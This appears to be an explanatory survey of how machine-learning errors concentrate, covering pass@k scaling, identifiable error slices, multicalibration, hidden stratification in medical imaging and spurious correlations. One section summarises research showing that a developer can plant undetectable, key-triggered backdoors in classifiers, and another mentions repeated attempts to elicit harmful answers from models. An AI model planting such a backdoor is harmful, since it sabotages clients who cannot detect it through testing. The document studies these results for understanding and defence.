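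An agent that always fails a task may fail differently each time, and some kinds of failure recur more than others. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, ran each task three times and found that when an agent made a data-science error on a task in any run, it did so in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning errors and 8.3% for trouble with tools or running code.

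With many tries, the results also show how many questions are close to hopeless. Let *p* be the chance that a model answers a question correctly on one try. If the tries are independent, the chance of *k* failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ

This falls exponentially as *k* grows. The average over many questions can fall much more slowly. If *f*(*p*) describes how the success probabilities are distributed across questions, the average chance of *k* failures is

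*F*(*k*) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ *f*(*p*) d*p*

Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that *f*(*p*) = 1. The integral is then 1/(*k* + 1). On the first try the model fails half the time, as it would if every question had *p* = ½. After ten tries, 9.1% of questions remain unsolved with the even spread, compared with 0.1% if *p* is always ½. After 100 tries, the figures are about 1% and practically zero. Qwen3.8-27B, which succeeded on 51.7% of its attempts, had about 10.7% of the tasks unsolved after 20 tries, more than twice what an even spread would leave.

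After *k* tries, the model has probably solved most questions whose *p* is well above 1/*k*, so the remaining failures come mainly from questions with smaller *p*. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, consider distributions in which *f*(*p*) is close to *C p*ᵇ⁻¹ when *p* is small, where *C* and *b* are positive constants. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of what follows. Substitute *z* = *pk*. For large *k*, (1 − *z*/*k*)ᵏ approaches e⁻ᶻ, and *p*ᵇ⁻¹ d*p* becomes *k*⁻ᵇ *z*ᵇ⁻¹ d*z*, so

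*F*(*k*) ≈ *C k*⁻ᵇ ∫₀^∞ e⁻ᶻ *z*ᵇ⁻¹ d*z* = *C* Γ(*b*) *k*⁻ᵇ

The integral equals the gamma function Γ(*b*), which does not depend on *k*. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power of *k*, even though the rate for each question falls exponentially. When *b* is smaller, more questions have *p* near zero and the average falls more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies that the probabilities have this distribution near zero.

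Researchers found both patterns in real data from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and from repeated attempts to make well-known models answer 159 harmful prompts. For a harmful prompt, *p* is the elicitation probability, which researchers also use to forecast rare failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law. Attackers got a harmful answer to every prompt within the allowed number of tries, so there was no group of prompts with *p* near zero to slow the change in the average.

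Concentrated errors do not always produce a power law. For the model that fails 30% of the time in one slice, the average chance of *k* failures is 0.05 × 0.3ᵏ, which falls exponentially because the model has a good chance of success on every question. The power law depends on questions with *p* close to zero, which are the hardest to measure because a hundred tries can barely distinguish a success probability of one in a thousand from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the whole distribution, but *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one version of the method overweighted the hardest questions when the true probabilities were evenly spread.

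## What makes a region of error identifiable

The inputs a model gets wrong always form a region, so saying that its errors fall in an identifiable region means little without specifying which tests a user can run on an input.

### Identifiable relative to a class of tests

A test is a procedure *c* that takes an input *x*, without the right answer, and returns 1 or 0. Let *C* be a class of tests, for example all rules that combine up to four recorded attributes of a patient. A region *S* is identifiable relative to *C* if some test in *C* returns 1 on exactly the inputs in *S*. *S* is an identifiable region of error if it also contains at least a share γ of all inputs and the model's conditional error rate there exceeds the headline rate by at least a chosen margin.

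The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, a 2017 paper on fairness by Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues. The classes in the paper range from combinations of four attributes, through small decision trees, to every test that a computer can run efficiently. A richer class makes more regions identifiable. If *C* contains every possible function, it includes one that marks exactly the model's errors, so any set of errors counts as identifiable and the definition again rules nothing out.

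They illustrate the point with a forecaster who predicts the weather for ten winter days a year ahead. The forecast is an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are badly off on A's two dry days. "Days in city A" is an identifiable region, but "dry days in city A" is not, because nobody could have picked out the dry days beforehand.

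On yes-or-no tasks, a test that marked exactly the model's errors would amount to a perfect model, because the user could reverse every marked answer. A slice with a 60% error rate would also be easy to improve by reversing its answers. Slices with error rates below 50% are harder to improve, because reversing their answers would add errors.

### The patching argument

If someone can recognise a slice and has a better predictor for it, they can correct the model. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, turned this observation into a theorem. They proposed that companies pay outsiders who find groups on which a model does poorly, much as software firms pay for reports of security bugs. The argument has three premises:

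1. A test *g* marks a slice that makes up a share μ of all inputs.
2. Another predictor, *h*, has an error rate on that slice at least Δ lower than the original model *f*.
3. The operator can run *g* on each input before deciding which predictor will answer.

The operator then uses *h* wherever *g* returns 1 and *f* everywhere else. Errors outside the slice stay the same and the error rate inside it falls by at least Δ, so

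new headline error rate ≤ old headline error rate − μΔ

Model B from the earlier example has a headline error rate of 2% but errs on 40% of a slice that holds 4% of inputs. If another predictor that errs on only 10% of the slice handled those inputs, the headline rate would fall by 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012, from 2% to 0.8%.

If every patch lowers the overall error rate by at least 0.1 percentage points, a model that starts at 2% can receive at most 20 patches. Where slices overlap, a later patch could undo part of an earlier one, but Globus-Harris and colleagues give a version of the procedure that prevents this, apart from small statistical errors.

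The premise most likely to fail is that a better predictor exists. Some inputs are hard for everyone, such as photographs of partly covered faces, which is why the scheme requires outsiders to submit *h* along with *g*. Nobody can patch a Bayes optimal model, which makes the best possible use of the information in its inputs, but its errors may still be highly concentrated. For example, the best possible rain forecasts may be wrong often on a stormy coast but rarely in a desert town. A high error rate in an identifiable slice therefore doesn't by itself show that the model could have done better there.

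Globus-Harris and colleagues also prove that a pair of a test and a better predictor exists for every model that is not Bayes optimal, but their proof gives no general way to find it.

### Why such slices survive training

Training is supposed to lower the average error, so it should already have removed any errors in a slice that someone could fix. One common reason it doesn't is that the slice has too little data. In a training set of 1,000 examples, a slice with 4% of inputs has about 40 examples, and a slice with 0.1% has about one. If the people who collected the data missed a group altogether, the test set will lack it too, and the model can appear to do well on every group even if it does badly on the missing one.

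Sometimes the data lack information that a better predictor would need, such as a symptom that nobody recorded. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, the developers should probably collect better data on that group. The labels can also be too coarse, as when one label covers several forms of a disease, so the model isn't trained to tell them apart.

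The learner may also never have searched for the slice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender whose algorithm concentrates on the most profitable customers and gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. The predictions are right on average for the community but too low for the members who would repay, even if the lender could identify them from its records.

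A thorough search can take a great deal of computation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that removing all the systematic errors that a given class of tests can detect is as hard as weak agnostic learning, in which a learner must find a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in the class does clearly better. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for many rich classes, so a slice can be very hard to discover even if it is easy to recognise once described.

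### Multicalibration

The property that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aimed for is called multicalibration. It applies to models that output probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 70% chance, about 70% turn out positive. It is multicalibrated with respect to *C* if this also holds within every group that a test in *C* can mark. For every such group *S* and every predicted value *v*,

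| average true probability among members of *S* given the value *v*, minus *v* | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. (The formal definition ignores some values that the model rarely uses.)

Such a predictor always exists. If a circuit (a fixed arrangement of elementary logical operations) with *s* operations can recognise each group, and each group holds at least a share γ of the population, then a circuit with at most a constant times *s*/(α⁴γ) operations can compute a multicalibrated predictor. With α at 0.1 and γ at 4%, the bound is 250,000 times *s*, before multiplying by the constant, so the theorem mainly shows what is possible in principle. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to make an existing predictor multicalibrated without increasing its squared error.

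A multicalibrated model can still have higher error rates in some groups than in others, but its predicted probabilities show where the errors are concentrated. For example, it may give every case in some slice a 50% chance and be wrong about half of them. If a user treats every case with a predicted chance of 10% as a "no", about 10% of those answers will be wrong, and no test in *C* can pick out a sizeable group among those cases with a very different error rate.

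### The hard-core lemma

The patching argument starts from a slice and arrives at a better model. Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma, a 1995 theorem in computational complexity, starts from the absence of a good model and arrives at a set of hard inputs. It concerns a function *f* that assigns "yes" or "no" to every input. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, give a version that amounts to this:

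- **Assumption:** every circuit of size *s* gets at least a share δ of all inputs wrong.
- **Conclusion:** there is a set *H*, with at least a share 2δ of all inputs, on which every circuit of a smaller size *s*′ is wrong at least ½ − ε of the time.

Suppose every circuit of size *s* gets at least 1% of inputs wrong. Different circuits might fail on different inputs, so that for each input there are some circuits that get it right. By the lemma, there is still one set with at least 2% of inputs on which all the smaller circuits do little better than guessing. The set cannot in general be larger, because a circuit that guessed on 2% of inputs and got the rest right would be wrong on 1% of inputs overall.

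*Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) explains that the usual proof works by boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. If there were no such set, then every large enough set of inputs would have some small circuit that beats guessing on it. One could start with one small circuit, find the inputs it handles badly, add a circuit that beats guessing there, and repeat. A majority vote among these circuits would eventually be right on more than 1 − δ of all inputs, which contradicts the hardness assumption as long as the whole vote fits into a circuit of size *s*.

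This is why the conclusion covers only smaller circuits. In the best version cited in Kumar's *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025), *s*′ is roughly *s* times ε²/log(1/δ). If ε is 0.1 and δ is 1%, the circuits in the conclusion are at least a hundred times smaller than those in the assumption. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting* (2024) proves that this loss in size is unavoidable in some cases. A large model may therefore do well on a set where all small ones do poorly.

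The lemma provides no test for membership of *H*, so it does not imply that errors always gather in a region that someone could find. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for a random 1% of inputs and "no" for the rest. No small circuit can do noticeably better than always answering "no", which gives an error rate of 1%. Let *H* consist of all the "yes" inputs and an equal number of "no" inputs chosen at random. Small circuits can only guess on this set, as the lemma requires. But no small circuit can recognise the set either, since that would mean finding a group in which half the answers are "yes" when the "yes" answers are scattered at random. The model that always answers "no" has an error rate of about 1% in every sizeable slice that a small test can mark.

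Casacuberta and colleagues used multicalibration to locate hard sets within regions that a user can recognise. Their theorem divides the inputs of any yes-or-no function, hard or easy, into a limited number of regions, and a fairly small circuit can compute which region an input belongs to. If *b* is the share of the rarer answer within a region, then every large enough region contains a hard set that makes up at least a fraction 2*b* of it. The theorem still gives no test for whether an input is in the hard set, except when *b* is ½ and the hard set fills the whole region.

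The two hypothetical models with a 2% error rate show the difference. Suppose that each model gives the more common answer in every piece, and that no small circuit can do better:

| | Share of inputs | Share of rarer answer (*b*) | Hard set, as share of piece | Hard set, as share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, single piece | 100% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Model B, bad slice | 4% | 40% | 80% | 3.2% |
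| Model B, everything else | 96% | about 0.4% | about 0.8% | 0.8% |

Each model's hard sets add up to 4% of all inputs, so the models look the same under the original lemma. The division into pieces shows that most of model B's hard inputs lie in a slice that a user can recognise, while model A's are scattered where no test in the class would find them.

### Failures that no efficient test can find

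Model A's errors would show up in an ordinary test as part of its 2% error rate, but a malicious developer can plant failures that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this in two settings.

Suppose a client who receives a classifier from a developer can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and is limited to efficient (polynomial-time) computation. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can put a backdoor in any classifier and keep a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the classifier returns whatever output they choose. Without the key, the client has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier's output differs from the original's.

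In the other setting, the client can also inspect the classifier's parameters and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even then, no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. This stronger result covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and it depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

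The inputs that trigger the failure must be a tiny share of ordinary data, since otherwise a random test sample would expose them, so they barely change the overall error rate. These theorems concern deliberate sabotage and are not evidence that ordinary training produces failures this well hidden. But they mean that testing alone cannot, in general, establish that a model from an untrusted source has no hidden failures.

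### Predicting failure on single questions

To measure how much of a real language model's error is identifiable, researchers train a second, usually simpler, predictor to estimate from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. They often report the result as an AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answers correctly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Using the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question also gives 0.5.

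Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales. The scales cover demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. With these ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, they predicted the success of 15 language models, the most accurate of which was OpenAI's o1. The study's 2025 preprint, by Zhou and colleagues, compares this method with two others that work directly from the text:

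| Average AUROC | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical summary of the words used | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The words in a question were nearly as useful as its rated demands for identifying errors on familiar tasks, but they were useless on new benchmarks. A slice defined by wording may therefore identify errors on one test but not another.

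These figures probably overstate how well anyone can pick out the hard questions within a single test. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a predictor can score well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) measured this effect on 5,230 tasks for AI agents from 17 benchmarks. Assigning every task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave an AUROC of 0.806, although this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Even assigning all tasks the same difficulty gave 0.715, because the evaluation pooled agents of very different ability. Within each benchmark, the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new to it.

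Tests that use a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question, can predict its errors better than tests that use only the text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes on these activations, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.91 on mathematics and programming. The advantage over text-only tests varied a lot. For one small coding model, the probe scored 0.91 and a classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.86. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe scored 0.881 and prompt length scored 0.657.

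*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and Gonzalvez Hawthorne, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia worked on other knowledge questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. More reasoning can also make failures harder to predict. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so part of the decline occurred because the original probe was too simple.

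AUROC does not measure how many failures an operator would catch with a given amount of checking. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) reports that, among prompts researchers had corrupted, the 10% that a probe rated riskiest contained between 16% and 33% of all failures. This is better than choosing prompts at random, but far short of model B, where 4% of inputs contain 80% of the errors.

Researchers have found hardly any features that predict difficulty on some tests, such as WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) reports that all but one of the existing methods tested explained almost none of the variation in difficulty between WinoGrande questions. A new method, which looks for plain-language explanations, explained some of it.

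Errors can gather on particular inputs even when nobody can tell in advance which ones. Shi and Assunção studied seven models that each tried to fix the same 500 software problems (*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, 2026). The share of 16 other models that failed on a problem predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.92. Computing that share requires running the other models and grading their work, so it can't be done from the input alone. Predictors based on the record of an agent's work so far reached an AUROC of only about 0.62.

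Chance variation between attempts also limits how well any test on the input can predict errors. Shi and Assunção analysed repeated attempts by two older Llama models at 522 software problems. Differences in problem difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and chance differences between attempts accounted for 42%.

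## Hidden stratification, or unlabelled subgroups inside a class

Hidden stratification occurs when one labelled class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs very differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, some in the middle of the lung and some near its edge. A model trained only on that label may find one kind easily and often miss another.

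### How a coarse label lets a subgroup fail

Suppose a rare subgroup makes up a share α of a class. Training lowers the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are, and each subgroup counts towards that average in proportion to its size, as it does in the overall error rate. A change that lowers the loss on the rare subgroup by one unit therefore lowers the average only if it raises the loss on the common subgroup by less than α/(1 − α) units, or about 0.05 when α is 5%.

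Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) prove in *No Subclass Left Behind* that a model can fail almost completely on a rare subgroup. They construct data with two classes, each containing a common and a rare subgroup, for which a straight boundary can correctly classify nearly every example in all four subgroups. Ordinary training instead picks a boundary that suits the common subgroups. As α shrinks, accuracy on the worst subgroup falls towards zero, whereas training aimed at the worst subgroup brings its accuracy close to 100%.

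They also point out that if two subgroups of a class looked identical in the model's internal features, the model would do equally well on both, so a neglected subgroup must leave some trace in those features. The larger the gap in accuracy, the easier the subgroups are to separate. But this argument compares cases with the same right answer, and a doctor with a new X-ray doesn't yet know the right answer.

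### Hips, bones and collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) provided the founding evidence in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They expected a model to do worse on a subgroup if it is rare, its training labels are often wrong, its distinguishing features are subtle, or it lacks a spurious correlate, which is a feature that usually accompanies the right answer without determining it.

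They tested the first two conditions on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 classes, each made up of five equally common subclasses. They trained a network on the 20 class labels alone. In some classes, accuracy on the worst subclass was more than 30 percentage points below accuracy on the whole class. When they removed three quarters of the training photographs of dolphins, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on the whole class of marine mammals. When they mislabelled a quarter of the mountain photographs, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% on mountains and from 87% to 82% on the class that includes them.

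The medical results use two measures, sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, which depends on the flagging threshold. AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it, regardless of the threshold.

| Task and measure | Subgroup | Share of class | Whole class | Subgroup result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
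| Hip fracture (sensitivity) | Subtle fractures | 6% | 0.981 | 0.900 |
| Hip fracture (sensitivity) | Cervical fractures | 13% | 0.981 | 0.911 |
| Bone abnormality (AUC) | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Bone abnormality (AUC) | Metalwork | 11% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Collapsed lung (AUC) | No chest drain | 20% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Collapsed lung (AUC) | Chest drain | 80% | 0.87 | 0.94 |

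(If the three AUCs for collapsed lungs came from exactly the same images, the figure for the whole class should be about 0.91.)

The hip model had an overall AUC of 0.994, which is excellent by the usual standard. It missed about 12 of 643 fractures. Based on the reported sensitivities, about seven of those were cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. The AUCs for the hip subgroups did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, but at the threshold chosen for use, their sensitivities differed significantly from the overall sensitivity.

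The bone X-rays came from MURA, a collection where each case is labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Degenerative joint disease was the most common abnormality that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, so rarity cannot explain the model's poor results on it. Its signs are subtle and its labels were poor, with only 60% of its cases labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of fractures. Metalwork, such as screws and plates, was the rarest of the three subgroups but the easiest to detect, probably because metal stands out clearly on an X-ray. The poor results on degenerative joint disease probably matter little to patients, since it is seldom urgent or unexpected.

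The gap on collapsed lungs is much more worrying. The model was trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and followed the design of CheXNet, a well-known system. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, but a patient with a chest drain is already being treated and is at almost no risk of harm from the collapse. A hospital would therefore want the model mainly to find untreated cases, yet four fifths of the positive cases in the test had drains. When the model flagged an X-ray, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

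### Fuller labels, error audits and clustering

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of measuring hidden stratification. For the hip and bone images they used fuller labels, where an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and marks them in the test set. This measures the model's performance on every listed subgroup directly, and a professional body could agree on a standard list. But it takes a lot of expert time, it misses any subgroup nobody thought of, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

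A radiologist discovered the problem with the drains by auditing the model's errors and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. An audit doesn't require a list of subgroups, but it depends on what the auditor happens to notice, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for a pattern to be visible.

The third method used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group all the test images in a class by similar internal features, and then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The method failed on the bone X-rays. Degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, although it accounted for 43% of all abnormal cases. Someone looking through those two clusters would have been unlikely to discover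 the model's main weakness.

### Could the gaps be chance?

Anyone who checks enough subgroups will find some that look bad. If a model errs on 10% of every kind of case, and someone divides 1,000 test cases into 20 groups of 50, the worst group will typically have an error rate of around 18%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues checked for this on CIFAR-100 by shuffling the subclass labels within each class, which produced groups of the same size with no common subject. The variance in accuracy between groups fell by 66% on average. Chance therefore accounts for some of the original spread but not most of it. In the hip study, two of nine subgroups had significantly lower sensitivity at the 1% level. With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce two or more such results about 0.3% of the time. (The nine overlap, so this is only a rough guide.)

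The drain result needs a different check, because the auditor noticed the pattern in the same test set used to calculate the figures. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested a public version of CheXNet on X-rays from a hospital in Munich. On the emergency unit's X-rays, none of which showed tubes or other foreign material, the model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.719, compared with the 0.889 that CheXNet's developers had reported.

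### Training for the worst cluster

Sohoni and colleagues used clustering to repair models as well as to test them. Their method, GEORGE, starts by training an ordinary model on the coarse labels. It then takes the model's internal features for the training examples, simplifies them to one or two dimensions, and clusters the examples within each class. The program chooses the number of clusters itself and looks for small clusters inside large ones, because standard methods often overlooked the small groups where models did worst. Finally, it trains a new model *f* to minimise

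max over clusters *c* of (1/*n*_c) Σ loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the *n*_c examples in cluster *c*. Training of this kind, called group distributionally robust optimisation, lowers the average loss of whichever cluster is doing worst, however small it is.

GEORGE was tested on four tasks: telling land birds from water birds when 95% of the birds appear against the expected background, detecting blond hair when only 6% of the blond people are men, sorting handwritten digits into low and high when 8s are scarce, and telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones.

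| | Worst subgroup, ordinary training | Worst subgroup, GEORGE | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (accuracy) | 63.3% | 76.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Blond hair (accuracy) | 40.3% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 94.6% |
| Digits (accuracy) | 93.9% | 95.7% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Skin lesions (AUC) | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.957 | 0.927 |

(The abstract gives a gain of up to 22 points. That comes from a run on the birds in which the data used to choose the final model contained more of the rare subgroups.)

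GEORGE helped a good deal on two tasks, though it slightly lowered overall accuracy. On the blond hair task, it fell far short of the 89.3% that the same training achieved with the true subgroup labels. Its clusters also exposed the problem but made it look smaller than it was. The ordinary hair model was 56.7% accurate on the worst cluster and 40.3% accurate on the worst true subgroup.

These gains are weak evidence that the subgroups were identifiable. On the bird and hair tasks, GEORGE clustered examples by how far they lay across the first model's decision boundary, and Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to picking the examples that model got wrong. Blond men could make up as little as 14% of the cluster meant to capture them. With features from a network trained on a huge, general image collection, that share rose to 93% and accuracy on the worst subgroup rose to 87.3%.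 But GEORGE's automatic criterion would not have selected those features, and they gave worse results on the other tasks.

A recent method clusters medical images by appearance alone, without using class labels. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, applied six existing training methods to skin and breast images, first balancing performance across known groups such as age and sex, and then across the clusters. For five of the six, using the clusters raised the average AUC of the worst-performing known group by 0.004 to 0.018. They prove that protecting the worst cluster protects every known group, assuming that each known group consists of whole clusters. Their clusters mixed men with women and old with young, so the proof does not explain the result.

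### Harder cases or a worse model

A subgroup may have a high error rate because its cases are hard for anyone. Sohoni and colleagues define a task's inherent hardness as the lowest error any model could achieve on its worst subgroup, and distinguish it from errors that arise because training neglects small groups. Untreated collapsed lungs are a plausible example of hard cases, since they are often small and radiologists commonly miss them.

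The results from Munich show that the difficulty of the images is not the whole explanation. On the emergency X-rays where CheXNet scored 0.719, the combined judgement of three trainee radiologists scored 0.964, and that of three trainee doctors from other specialties 0.837. Senior radiologists supplied the right answers by reading the same images, which may have favoured human readers. Rudolph and colleagues also used a set of more than 6,000 X-rays of patients lying down to test how well the model separated collapsed lungs without a tube from healthy lungs with one. Even for the largest collapses, with a gap of more than two centimetres between the lung and the chest wall, the AUC was 0.550, not significantly better than guessing. When the collapsed lungs had a tube and the healthy lungs did not, the AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875, depending on the size of the collapse.

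*Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 for two systems whose data excluded all images with drains. The comparison with CheXNet is loose because the patients were different and the labels more detailed, but a model can evidently learn to find collapsed lungs without relying on drains.

In the skin lesion data, one subgroup seems to have a lower AUC because its cases are harder. GEORGE's clustering found an unlabelled subgroup of benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy because doctors could not classify them by eye. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions, and training with the true subgroup labels did not improve the lower figure. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that these cases are probably harder in themselves, though a larger model might still do better. Knowing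 about the gap is still useful, because a clinic that set one threshold from the overall results would miss more cancers than it intended among lesions of this kind.

### Monitoring subgroups in hospitals

Hospitals and regulators usually check a model on recorded groups such as sex and age, but these groups can be a poor guide to the cause of a gap in performance. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found in *Slicing Through Bias* that different rates of chest drains seemed to explain most of the gap between men and women in the detection of collapsed lungs.

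In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (MICCAI 2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues looked for subgroups without such records. They used a simplified version of Domino, the search program described earlier, that doesn't see the correct answers. It sorts images by the model's output and by features from CLIP, a general-purpose network trained on images and text, so a hospital could assign a new image to a subgroup before anyone knew the diagnosis. On chest X-rays, where the model had to detect an enlarged heart, the program consistently found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most subgroups were near 90%. None of the recorded groups had accuracy that low. On skin lesions, it found a subgroup of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases with 5% accuracy, meaning the model had called about 95% of the benign ones malignant.

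A follow-up study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 discovered subgroups of chest X-rays and corrected for the number of comparisons. When each subgroup was compared with the remaining images, accuracy differed significantly in 11 subgroups, sensitivity in seven, and AUC in only one. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered subgroups, compared with 80% to 94% across recorded groups.

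Much of that range could come from differences in how common the condition was, from 8% of one subgroup to 61% of another. The model had an overall sensitivity of 47% and a specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly classified as negative) of 94%. If both rates were the same in every subgroup, accuracy would be 90% where the condition was rarest and 65% where it was most common. The subgroup with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as positive. Its low accuracy mainly means that about four in ten of those positive results were wrong, which an ordinary check of positive results would also reveal.

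The differences in sensitivity are harder to dismiss. In a subgroup made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts. Its AUC in this subgroup was 0.77, so it still ranked patients better than chance, and a lower threshold might catch some of the missed cases. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist. They also retrained the model to do better on a poorly handled subgroup that contained many pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on X-rays with pacemakers, but there were only 200 of these, so the gain could be due to chance.

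Discovered subgroups can be hard to interpret, and several of these had no clear description. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that starts from attributes doctors already understand, such as age, image quality and the angle of an X-ray. Programs estimate these attributes from each image, and CAPRA corrects the estimates using a small set of cases with full records. The researchers added CAPRA to five training methods and tested them on retinal photographs, skin lesion images and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of 15 comparisons, and balanced accuracy improved in 11.

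CAPRA produced the biggest gains with a method that had done very badly without it. The best method on retinal photographs still improved from 66.9% to 79.0% on its worst group. On chest X-rays, however, CAPRA lowered the strongest method's worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5% and its balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. CAPRA also covers only attributes that someone has chosen in advance, so it would have revealed the problem with chest drains only if someone had already thought to record them.

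## Spurious correlations and the cases where they mislead

When a model relies on a spurious correlate, such as the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs, its errors concentrate in the cases where the correlate points to the wrong answer.

### A shortcut that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and the background matches the animal in 950 of the photographs. A model that looks only at the background has an average error rate of 5%, but all 50 errors are on the exceptions, such as a cow on a beach.

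A large network can also memorise the 50 exceptions by incidental details, such as a fence in one of the photographs. That removes the training error, but it doesn't help with a new cow on a new beach:

| Error rate | Expected background | Exceptions | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only, training set | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Background plus memory, training set | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Background plus memory, new photographs | 0% | 100% | 5% |

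If someone uses the model in a place where half the animals stand on the unexpected ground, its error rate rises to 50%.

To find the exceptions, a user has to check the animal as well as the background. If the exceptions are split equally between cows and camels, 475 of the 500 sandy photographs show camels and 25 show cows, so the error rate on sand is 5%, the same as on grass.

### Why training prefers the shortcut

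One reason models rely on spurious features is that the feature that determines the answer may be hard to read. If the animal in a photo is blurred, for example, the background adds information about what it is. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, so relying on one can improve results as long as new data resemble the training data.

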